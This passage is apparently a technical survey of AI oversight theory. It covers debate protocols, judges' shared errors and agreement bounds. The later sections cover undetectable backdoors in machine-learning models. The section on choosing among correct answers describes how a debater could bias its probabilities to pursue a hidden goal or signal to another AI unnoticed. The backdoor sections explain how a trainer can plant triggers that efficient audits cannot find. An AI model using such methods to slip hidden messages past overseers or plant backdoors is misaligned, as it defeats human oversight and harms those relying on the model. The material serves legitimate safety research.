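Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice split claims as before but no longer ask Bob to find her mistake. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. He begins by giving a probability for the main claim, and each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
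2. She splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the ones before it.
4. If these probabilities imply a different value for the current claim, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction and loses points for having predicted the opposite.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human answer takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

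Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is almost certainly true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she splits that subclaim the same way, his error falls to about a hundredth of a percentage point. Alice can improve her score only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities leave out, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

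An honest Alice can still beat a lying Bob. Suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of 10%. Either he keeps lying until a human's answer exposes him, or he switches to the truth and contradicts his earlier estimate, changing it in the direction Alice predicted. The points at stake grow more than sixteenfold each round, so Alice wins more when Bob is exposed than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

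Under the theorem, if Alice answers honestly, can answer every subclaim herself and has a sufficiently stable argument, her expected score is close to $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the question. If she is right on only a fraction $p$ of questions, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to about $p/n$. Alice therefore scores higher by answering honestly, and the difference becomes visible in training after about $n$ debates. In an ordinary debate where Bob picked subclaims at random, finding a single flaw could take $n^c$ debates, where $n^c$ is the length of the full argument.

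This Bob depends on Alice's strategy, so the matching concept is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. When Alice commits first, she answers more than a fraction $1-4\varepsilon$ of questions correctly (over 96% at $\varepsilon = 1\%$) in every approximate equilibrium, provided she can answer the subclaims and has stable arguments on nearly all questions. This guarantee is an average over a distribution of questions, so the judge could still reach the wrong verdict on the few that matter most.

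The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with one who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If Alice has any strategy that can distinguish his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates to remove the difference, and then repeats. This is a form of gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The number of adjustments is bounded, so the final Bob is a circuit of bounded size that can consult Alice. But computing each adjustment requires the true answers, which take exponential computing power to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm "cannot be run". Their theorem shows that a good Bob of bounded size exists, but not that training would find him.

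The size of Bob's circuit is also a problem. It grows with $2^{2q}$ because the construction tracks every combination of answers to the $q$ subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat $q$ as a constant, but they set it to about $c(8/\varepsilon)^c$, and the method saves work only if $c$ is greater than 1. With $c=2$ and $\varepsilon$ just under its maximum of 1/2, $(8/\varepsilon)^c$ is already 256, and $2^{2\times 256}$ has 155 digits. A trained estimator might be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

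### What stability excludes

In the theorem, an argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot cause a large error in its conclusion. The main theorem uses a version in which changing every subclaim's probability by less than $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion's probability by less than $\varepsilon/2$.

Suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims, all of which are true and necessary. Bob can lie by giving the claim a 37% chance of being true, then give each subclaim a 99% chance in the next round. His estimates are consistent, since $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$, and each subclaim estimate is off by only one percentage point, so an honest Alice has almost no error to expose. If the claim needed only a majority of the subclaims, estimates of 99% would imply that it was almost certainly true, and Bob would incur a large penalty for his 37%.

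Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that stability matters for usefulness, not safety. Without it, Alice may fail to win with a true argument, but she still can't profit from a false one. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but said that usefulness had always been the difficulty, because a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked how to tell those arguments from honest ones that look the same, and she thinks the new protocol doesn't solve their original examples. It excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct, which covers most of mathematics and much of engineering. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of the problem.

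One way to make an argument stable is to support each human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if there is enough such evidence, but safety then depends on the evidence being independent, and the debate provides no way to check that. Ten studies that all use the same faulty dataset would pass as ten independent pieces of evidence, and the majority vote could give the wrong answer.

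The theorem also assumes that the debaters are alike. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that the two must share the same heuristics, as copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to direct the argument in ways Bob can't counter.

### Sampling the subclaims that matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules and stronger guarantees. Everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining the answers to subclaims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit $\rho$ for how sensitive a step may be.

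1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the result exceeds $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate continues with it.
4. After $d$ rounds, a human answer settles the last claim.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many bits an algorithm must read. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight $t_i \ge 0$, making the sum of the weights as small as possible while every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. That sum is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$.

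If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so the subclaims she lied about form a sensitive set. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most $\rho$, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$, without needing to know which answers are wrong.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 published papers on some question support her claim, and the claim is true if a majority do. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, or just over 1/4, of catching a lie. The sensitivity is 66/17, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

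If each paper's support depends on a similar vote among 99 further claims, and each of those claims depends on another such vote, the argument has three levels and $99^3 = 970{,}299$ paths. Bob follows one path per debate and reaches a false claim at the end of it with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$. About 290 debates would catch a lying Alice 99% of the time. In general, catching her with high probability takes on the order of $\rho^d \log n$ debates. The gap between the number of debates and the number of paths grows with depth. At six levels, $\rho^d$ is $4^6 = 4{,}096$, while the argument has about 940 billion paths.

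Suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her. A single false one would remove her majority, and Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. The sensitivity is 50, and three such levels give $50^3 = 125{,}000$. With the limit set at 4, Alice loses at once, even if her count is correct. A claim that needs all of its $q$ subclaims has sensitivity $q$, so random sampling is no better than an ordinary search. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because an argument that depends on a single fuzzy human judgement deserves suspicion anyway.

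Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it works whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice who can answer the subclaims and has an argument within the limit wins every debate. An honest Bob follows a procedure that doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, whereas in prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy had to be constructed for each Alice. The guarantee also holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be easier to reach in training, but report no experiments.

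The protocol needs very accurate human judges. To catch a lie that surfaces in one debate out of 64, the judge has to conclude that Alice lied if she loses even once. If people answered the final question wrongly 1% of the time, an honest Alice would get through 290 debates without a loss only about 5% of the time. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that human answers are always correct. Bob's calculation is simple for a vote, but it can require much more computation for a complicated rule on $q$ subclaims, which may have up to $2^q$ sensitive sets.

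### A limit on every such protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They give the overseer every advantage: Bob is honest and works together with the judge, and both see the whole tree of subclaims from the start. They assume that the questions at the ends of the tree are all different and that every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. If Bob and the judge together look up $m$ human answers, there is an alternative set of answers that reverses the conclusion but changes their probability of accepting it by at most $m/\rho^d$. To be right with probability $1-\delta$ in both cases, they need

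$$m \ge (1-2\delta)\,\rho^d.$$

The proof resembles the argument that a single prover can't establish the parity of a long list. Bob and the judge can look at only a few of the answers. When the sensitivity is high, the conclusion can be reversed by changing any of many sets of answers that overlap little, so at least one set consists mostly of answers they are unlikely to look at. In the three-level example with 66 papers out of 99, they need to look up nearly 60 answers, while the protocol uses about 290.

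The bound covers both the questions that the judge puts to people and Bob's own predictions of human answers. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with it because Bob has to work through the whole argument to find the error, even though the judge asks only one question. The bound also supports what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. If human judgement can be used only by asking for answers, and asking is the only way to learn whether a subclaim is true, then a large argument deserves trust only when random checks would expose its flaws.

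Real debaters may know more than this model allows. A mathematician often senses that a false lemma is wrong without checking every case, and Barnes thinks such high-level concepts are what separate the primality test from the search for factors. Bob has no such sense in the lower bound. Li and colleagues suggest either designing a protocol that uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or making an assumption about how human judgement works instead of treating it as a black box.

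### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues see the second debater as the weak point. They doubt that two models would have equal abilities and the right incentives, but they worry most that neither may be truthful, since lying may not be harder than refuting a lie. Their concern about equal abilities is serious for prover-estimator debate, because Irving's condition is that Bob must know what Alice knows. It matters less for the protocol of Li and colleagues, where Bob only calculates weights and picks at random. A trusted program could do that, as long as someone checks that each of Alice's splits is valid.

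Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols, in which the verifier checks a random sample of the human answers, rely on a similar condition, $\varepsilon$-robustness. Li and colleagues show that $\varepsilon$-robustness implies a sensitivity of at most about $1/\varepsilon$. Their own measure is more flexible, because Bob can concentrate his checks on the answers that matter. In the example of the 99 papers, checking a random paper finds a lie with probability 17/99, while checking a random one of the 66 that Alice says support her finds a lie with probability 17/66.

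When later questions depend on earlier answers, a prover that lies about an early answer also changes which questions come next, and could wait to see what the verifier checks before deciding what to claim. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover first send a short checksum of the answers at each level. This protocol is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the number of checks grows with the number of levels. Their more efficient protocol, which relies on a cryptographic commitment, avoids this growth but is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time.

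The three-level example compares the resources required, assuming a two-thirds majority at every step and a target of a 99% chance of catching a lie.

| Protocol | Human answers needed | Answers the AI must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | 970,299 |
| Debate with block sensitivity | About 290 | About 87,000 |
| Single prover with a cryptographic commitment | About 910 | 970,299 |

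Doubly-efficient debate uses the least human effort, but only because a second AI checks all 970,299 answers. The single prover also has to work out the whole argument, and the protocol of Chen and colleagues requires an explicit description of the computation in advance. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice can construct the argument as she goes and expands only the parts that Bob picks, but she must be able to answer the high-level subclaims without working through everything beneath them.

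Chen and colleagues' one-query protocol for low-degree oracles doesn't need robustness. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point and checks that the oracle maps the question polynomial's value there to the answer polynomial's value. This check almost certainly fails if even one answer is false. Li and colleagues' lower bound doesn't apply because the oracle is no longer a black box with arbitrary contents. Chen and colleagues hope to extend the method to oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. It is an open question whether human judgement has any structure that a verifier could use this way.

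## Theorems on what a correct verdict does not guarantee

The theorems on debate describe debaters who already know how the judge decides, but a model in training still has to learn what convinces the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* how many wrong answers the debaters give while learning this. They consider this the central question because they expect AIs to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people haven't learned, not by solving harder computational problems.

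### Learning from an unknown judge

Lechner and colleagues treat debate as online learning, in which a learner answers a series of questions, gets feedback after each one, and tries to make few mistakes in total. In each round, the environment poses a yes-or-no question, Alice proposes an answer, she and Bob debate it, and the judge gives a verdict.

The debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, but not which one it is. For each possible judge, every question has one right answer, which Alice could defend against any reply. Alice makes a mistake in a round if she proposes the other answer. After each question, the debaters see only the verdict, which can be wrong if they argued badly, whereas a learner in ordinary online learning sees the right answer.

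The usual goal of winning as many debates as possible is a poor guide for Bob. If Alice makes an irrefutable argument for the right answer in every round, Bob loses every debate whatever he does. All his strategies therefore have the same worst case, and even one that always helps Alice counts as optimal. In one example where Bob uses that strategy, Alice has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with a wrong answer and never changing it. Lechner and colleagues propose instead that Bob minimise his regret, the number of debates he lost but could have won. They prove that the number of mistakes is at most Alice's regret plus Bob's.

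But debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can still fail to learn. Suppose the environment can ask either one recurring question or any of infinitely many new ones. On the recurring question, the judge announces the right answer whatever the debaters argue. The answer to every new question is "no", but Alice can defend it only by guessing a secret bit, so Bob refutes her half the time. If all $T$ questions are new, no strategy can keep her expected regret below $T/2$. Her expected regret never exceeds $T/2$ if she answers the recurring question by flipping a coin each time, so this strategy also minimises worst-case regret. But if the environment asks only the recurring question, she keeps getting it wrong half the time. Cooperating debaters would remember the judge's first answer and make at most one mistake.

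In this example, the adversarial goal allows debaters not to learn, but it doesn't stop them from learning. An Alice who remembered the judge's answer would have the same worst-case regret. Training would probably produce that Alice, since every wrong answer to the recurring question loses her a debate. Cooperation also brings back the problem that debate was meant to solve. Cooperating debaters try to minimise mistakes, but an overseer who doesn't know the right answers can't count mistakes or reward debaters for avoiding them.

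### How a few wrong verdicts multiply

Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who gives at most $k$ wrong verdicts. They show that even if cooperating debaters can learn from a perfect judge with only $d$ mistakes, they may make on the order of $d \cdot k$ mistakes with this judge.

In the proof, the environment presents the same question every round, and there are $4d$ possible arguments. If the answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", exactly one argument convinces the judge. Alice and Bob can test two arguments per round, so they need $2d$ rounds to test them all. They alternate between "yes" and "no" during these rounds, so they make $d$ mistakes. If the judge fails to recognise the convincing argument the first $k$ times, Alice and Bob have to test every argument $k+1$ times.

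With $d = 10$, there are 40 arguments, and with a perfect judge the method settles the question within 20 rounds and makes 10 mistakes. With $k = 100$ wrong verdicts, the same method can take 2,020 rounds and make 1,010 mistakes. Ignoring constants, the lower bound on mistakes is $d \cdot k = 1{,}000$. The corresponding bound for ordinary online learning is $k + O(\sqrt{kL} + L)$, where $L$ plays the role of $d$. With $L = 10$, again ignoring constants, this is about 140. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised method that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average, so $d \cdot k$ is the right order of growth.

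Randomly timed errors can be harmful too. In another example, the debaters choose their arguments at random, and an error-free judge's verdict is right three times in four. A majority vote over past verdicts then finds the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, the verdict is right with probability $2/3 \times 3/4 = 1/2$, so the debaters learn nothing from it.

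### Errors that all judges share

The judge in the $d \cdot k$ example repeatedly overlooks the same argument, and human judges can do the same. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes human biases as highly correlated across judges and over time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight.

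If 11 judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 1% of the time. But if they all get the same fifth of the questions wrong, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and adding more such judges makes no difference. Shared errors therefore undermine any guarantee that relies on repeating a question or combining independent evidence, including those that rely on majority votes to make arguments stable in prover-estimator debate.

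Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Classical methods of combining votes assume that judges' errors are independent, but according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges' errors may not be, because the judges share training data and model families. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

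UK AISI's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a change to the rules of debate. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the human answers with his own. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument holds under every such choice. Her argument then also holds under the errors people actually make, even if all judges share them.

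As in cross-examination, a copy of Bob made before the debate can replace the full list of rejected questions. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out in advance which answers to reject, and that could be very hard.

It also matters which questions the fraction refers to. People might be wrong on only 1 in 1,000 of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer most debates towards the ones people get wrong. The fraction could instead refer to the questions that trained debaters ask. Overseers can observe these questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

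A commenter asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the right answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger and more expert teams, but this would miss any error that the experts share. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, but this sets $\varepsilon$ by usefulness rather than safety. The commenter also pointed out that an honest Alice can't defend a conclusion that depends on a few particular answers, because Bob can reject all of them. Safety here means that some true arguments lose, as stability does in prover-estimator debate.

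In its agenda, UK AISI poses the open problem of designing a version of prover-estimator debate in which the estimator blocks questions that exploit human bias. It also asks whether debate itself could settle if two pieces of evidence are independent. That would help only if the judges' shared biases didn't extend to questions about independence.

### Choosing among correct answers

Even if the judge makes no errors, a debater can often choose between several correct arguments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice, one of the debaters, can prove that it is using evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe that neglect was the cause, which nobody examined.

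In what Holland and colleagues call task-admissible latent optimisation, a debater pursues a hidden goal as far as it can while still winning often enough. They analyse it in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states a probability for each human judgement and Bob can successfully object only to errors above a certain size. Alice can raise every probability by a small amount $\Delta$ if some hidden fact is true and lower it by the same amount if it is false. This slightly biases the random draws in the transcript in a direction that depends on the hidden fact.

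If $\Delta$ is small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes, but the information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ over $T$ steps, until it nears its maximum. A larger $\Delta$ reveals more per step but makes a successful objection more likely. In the least sensitive case, $K = 1$, the theorem allows shifts of up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, ignoring constants, the transcript would reveal much of the hidden fact after about 5.8 million steps.

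The theorem measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether a reader would notice or be influenced by it. No person would spot such a small bias, so the result is better evidence that an AI could leave messages for another AI than that it could mislead a human judge. The bridge example is closer to ordinary persuasion, but the theorem doesn't measure that effect.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also challenge Alice's average error over the last $W$ steps. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, so this check can detect a constant bias about $\sqrt{W}$ times smaller than a check of one step can. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to examine every step in the window instead of just one. Holland and colleagues say the check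 limits this strategy but doesn't keep hidden information out of the transcript. For example, Alice could raise the odd-numbered probabilities and lower the even-numbered ones to signal that the fact is true, and do the reverse if it is false. Her average error would stay near zero.

UK AISI calls the wider difficulty the exploitable search problem. When a task such as giving research advice has many acceptable answers, an AI can repeatedly choose ones that serve another purpose, such as leaving openings for later attacks. Each answer would pass inspection on its own. Accepting only answers whose text has a randomly chosen hash value (a short string computed from the text) would not solve this, because the AI could keep the harmful content and reword the answer until the hash matched.

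The institute's researchers have also suggested a game that would force the AI, Alice, to choose at random. Bob secretly picks a property before Alice answers. He wins if her answer has that property and he can produce a similarly good answer without it. If Alice favours some answers over others, Bob can bet on whatever they have in common, so with unlimited computing power her best strategy is to choose uniformly among the best-scoring answers. This prevents her from pursuing a hidden goal, but if half of those answers contain a subtle flaw, she will choose a flawed one half the time.

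### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication humans and AIs need to agree on many objectives at once, such as the standards people usually want an AI to meet. In its model, $N$ agents, some human and some AI, consider $M$ objectives, each of which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs and private information about the state. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$, except with a small probability $\delta$. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The criterion requires only agreement, so the agents can meet it even if they are all wrong.

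Nayebi's lower bound is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. The proof in an earlier version, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives each agent a private number and makes the objective proportional to the sum. An agent needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to learn another's number accurately enough, because each bit halves the range of possible values. Each objective uses new numbers, so the cost grows in proportion to $M$.

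The factor $N^2$ comes from adding up this communication over all pairs of agents. In this example, however, the agents could avoid most of it by sending their numbers to one coordinator, who sends back the total. That takes about $2N$ messages of roughly $\log_2(N/\varepsilon)$ bits each, so the example supports growth in proportion to $N$, up to a logarithmic factor, but not $N^2$. Nayebi, in the plain-language summary *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, treats the number of objectives as the more fundamental bottleneck, because AIs mainly need to agree with people and not with each other.

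Even with the $N^2$ factor, the bound is small for moderate numbers of objectives and agents. For 1,000 objectives, ten agents and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, it is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, ignoring constants. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is intractable depends on there being exponentially many separate objectives, such as one for every possible state of the world. The theorem doesn't show that human values involve that many.

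The number of possible states, $D$, could be a more serious obstacle. Nayebi proves a lower bound on communication that grows in proportion to $D$ when the agents start with different beliefs, each message changes the odds only gradually, and the agents first establish shared beliefs by a particular method. For a task described by 40 yes-or-no features, $D$ is about a trillion. The bound doesn't cover every way of communicating, so agents that can exploit regularities among the states might need far fewer messages.

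A commenter on Nayebi's summary objected that an AI could learn most of what it needs about human values from its training text, after which people would only have to point it to the right part. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from, since the AI has to resolve the same ambiguity during training. The commenter answered that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about $10^{15}$ bits and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. The two points are compatible because the theorem bounds the total number of bits, not the human effort each one takes.

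## Cryptographic proofs that a hidden backdoor can escape every efficient test

In a debate, the judge sees only what the AIs say. An overseer who also has the model itself can test it on chosen inputs or read its weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this extra access may not help an overseer who didn't train the model, because in some settings a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

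"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. Snoogle can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's accuracy test misses this because the altered applications almost never occur among ordinary ones.

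### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. The honest procedure, Train, takes data and returns a classifier $h$ that labels each input $+1$ or $-1$. The tampered procedure, Backdoor, takes the same data and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. A third algorithm uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with the opposite label:

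$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, $h$ and $\tilde h$ are computationally indistinguishable. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that read the weights.

Measuring accuracy on random examples is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy. The definition also depends on which training procedure counts as honest, and later results use the freedom to choose this procedure. A backdoor that is undetectable among models from one procedure may be obvious among models from another.

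Goldwasser and colleagues also call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing many inputs before and after Snoogle alters them doesn't help anyone alter a new one. Snoogle would want this property because otherwise its first customer could set up a rival service.

They give three results, for different classes of model:

| Models covered | Auditor's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Black-box | Secure digital signatures exist |
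| Random Fourier features | White-box | Continuous learning with errors is hard |
| Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | White-box | Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard |

### Any classifier, if the auditor can only query it

The first theorem requires the weakest assumption, that secure signature schemes exist. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable.

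The tampered model gives the same output as the original on every input except those that contain a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. An auditor who can only query the model would have to submit such an input to notice a difference, so any efficient way to detect the backdoor would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because an attacker who has seen many genuine signatures still cannot efficiently forge a new one.

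The theorem doesn't protect Snoogle from a bank that reads the weights. The bank still couldn't find an input on which the two models differ, but it could see that part of the network checks signatures, which no loan classifier needs to do. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check.

The input must also have room for the signature, and signatures in common use are several hundred bits long. An image can hold one in the lowest bits of its pixels without looking different, but a loan form with five fields could hardly do so. The theorem therefore fits image classifiers better than the loan example that introduces it.

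### Networks whose weights hide the backdoor

The white-box theorem concerns a specific method, random Fourier features. The first layer has random weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ that training never changes, and training only chooses the weights $w_i$ of the last layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

In the honest procedure, each $g_i$ is a vector of independent normally distributed numbers. In the tampered one, the $g_i$ look the same but lie close to a hidden set of evenly spaced parallel planes. Telling the two apart is a form of continuous learning with errors, a version of the LWE problem that uses real numbers instead of integers. Moving an input by a secret vector perpendicular to the planes reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the classifier's decision.

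An efficient detector could be used to tell ordinary vectors from layered ones. Someone who received a batch of unknown kind could use it as a first layer, train the last layer in the usual way and run the detector on the result. The model would be honest if the vectors were ordinary and tampered with if they were layered. An efficient way to tell them apart would also give a fast quantum algorithm for two standard problems about short vectors in lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems is hard for quantum computers, which rules out an efficient detector. Quantum algorithms that exploit extra algebraic structure in some lattices don't refute this assumption, because it concerns lattices in general.

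Snoogle would have to tamper only with the random numbers. Even if it proved that it had used exactly the data and algorithm the bank specified, the model could still contain the backdoor unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

The theorem guarantees a reversed decision only for inputs that the classifier does not score too close to its decision threshold. The backdoor is also easy to replicate, because the owner adds the same vector to every input. A customer who has both the original and the changed version of an application can subtract one from the other to get the key.

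The key also has to be fairly large. If it changes $k$ coordinates of the input, its length is $2\sqrt{k}$, and the lattice problem that hides it has dimension about $k$. The theorem allows $k$ to be a tiny fraction of the input's size, but only in the limit of very large inputs. With 10,000 coordinates, a key that changed only 10 of them would rely on a lattice problem in about 10 dimensions, which is easy to solve. Deployed lattice cryptography uses dimensions in the hundreds, and at $k=400$ the key has length 40.

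Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never compared what the key's owner can do with what an outsider can do. They define a backdoor's strength as the ratio between what its owner can do and what an efficient outsider can do without the key, so the key gives an advantage only if the strength is above 1. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that the lattice-based backdoor has a strength below 1. This is probably because moving an input by a length of 1 in a typical direction already shifts each cosine by about a full cycle, and by a different random amount for each, which scrambles the features and should often change the decision. An applicant could therefore try a few random changes, all far smaller than Snoogle's, instead of paying the fee. The theorem proves that the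 tampering is undetectable, but it doesn't prove that the tampering gives Snoogle any advantage over an outsider.

The result for random ReLU networks is weaker. These networks also have a random first layer, but each unit outputs its weighted sum if positive and 0 otherwise, and training only sets a threshold for the average output. The result depends on the assumption that sparse PCA, the problem of distinguishing ordinary random vectors from ones that vary slightly more along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates, is hard. This hardness follows from a popular conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell whether a random graph with $n$ points contains a hidden group of fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ points all connected to one another.

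Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof for this case, and their key can only push decisions towards "yes". The network is also so simple that anyone can raise its average output by making the input longer, since with many units that average is close to the input's length divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$. The construction takes inputs of length 1 and shifts them by more than 1, so there is little reason to think the key's owner can do much that an outsider can't. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, use the same assumption to prove white-box undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers. However, they compare the tampered model with a copy of the original with random noise in its weights, not with the output of honest training.

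### Why this obstructs certificates of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Ordinary classifiers have many, and researchers have looked for ways to certify that a model has none. Undetectable backdoors limit such certification.

Suppose some training procedure always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and an efficient certifier approves 99% of them. If the procedure has an undetectable backdoor, the certifier must also approve 99% of the tampered classifiers, up to a negligible difference, even though every input to them has an adversarial example. Otherwise, the certifier could be used to detect the backdoor. It can avoid approving tampered classifiers only by also rejecting nearly all the robust ones. The argument also applies to training methods that nobody has invented yet.

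How far the conclusion applies depends on which theorem supplies the backdoor. The signature-based backdoor works with every training procedure, but only against certifiers that query the model, since a certifier that reads the weights could reject any network containing a signature check. Ruling out those certifiers too would require a white-box undetectable backdoor in a training procedure that produces robust models. Training with random Fourier features does not meet this requirement if outsiders can find better adversarial examples than the key's owner can. The 2022 theorems therefore give reason to doubt certifiers that read the weights, but do not prove that they fail.

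The argument also assumes that the certifier must judge the model as delivered. It doesn't cover mitigation, where the bank changes how it uses the model without determining whether anyone has tampered with it.

### Models that are already obfuscated

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that scrambling the whole network with indistinguishability obfuscation is too weak a way to hide the signature check. This kind of obfuscation conceals which of two equivalent programs someone has scrambled, but it doesn't make a scrambled network look like one that came straight from training.

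Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues got around this in 2024, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by redefining the honest procedure. In their version, the firm trains a network, converts it to a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. They argue that firms have good reason to do this because an ordinary network's weights can reveal trade secrets and training data. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, every procedure of this form has a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. None of the 2022 results had both properties.

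The proof uses a hypothetical third model, intermediate between the honest one and the tampered one. In the tampered model, only someone who knows the secret seed of a pseudorandom generator can activate the trigger, and the model contains the generator's output so that it can check the seed. In the hypothetical model, a truly random string replaces that output. With 128-bit seeds, the probability that any seed produces this string is at most $2^{-128}$, so almost certainly no input can activate the trigger.

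A model with a dead trigger, one that no input activates, computes the same function as the honest model, so after obfuscation no efficient test can distinguish the two. The models with dead and live triggers differ only in whether one string is random or pseudorandom, which no efficient test can determine. An efficient detector that separated the honest model from the tampered one would have to distinguish one of these two pairs, which would break either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom generator.

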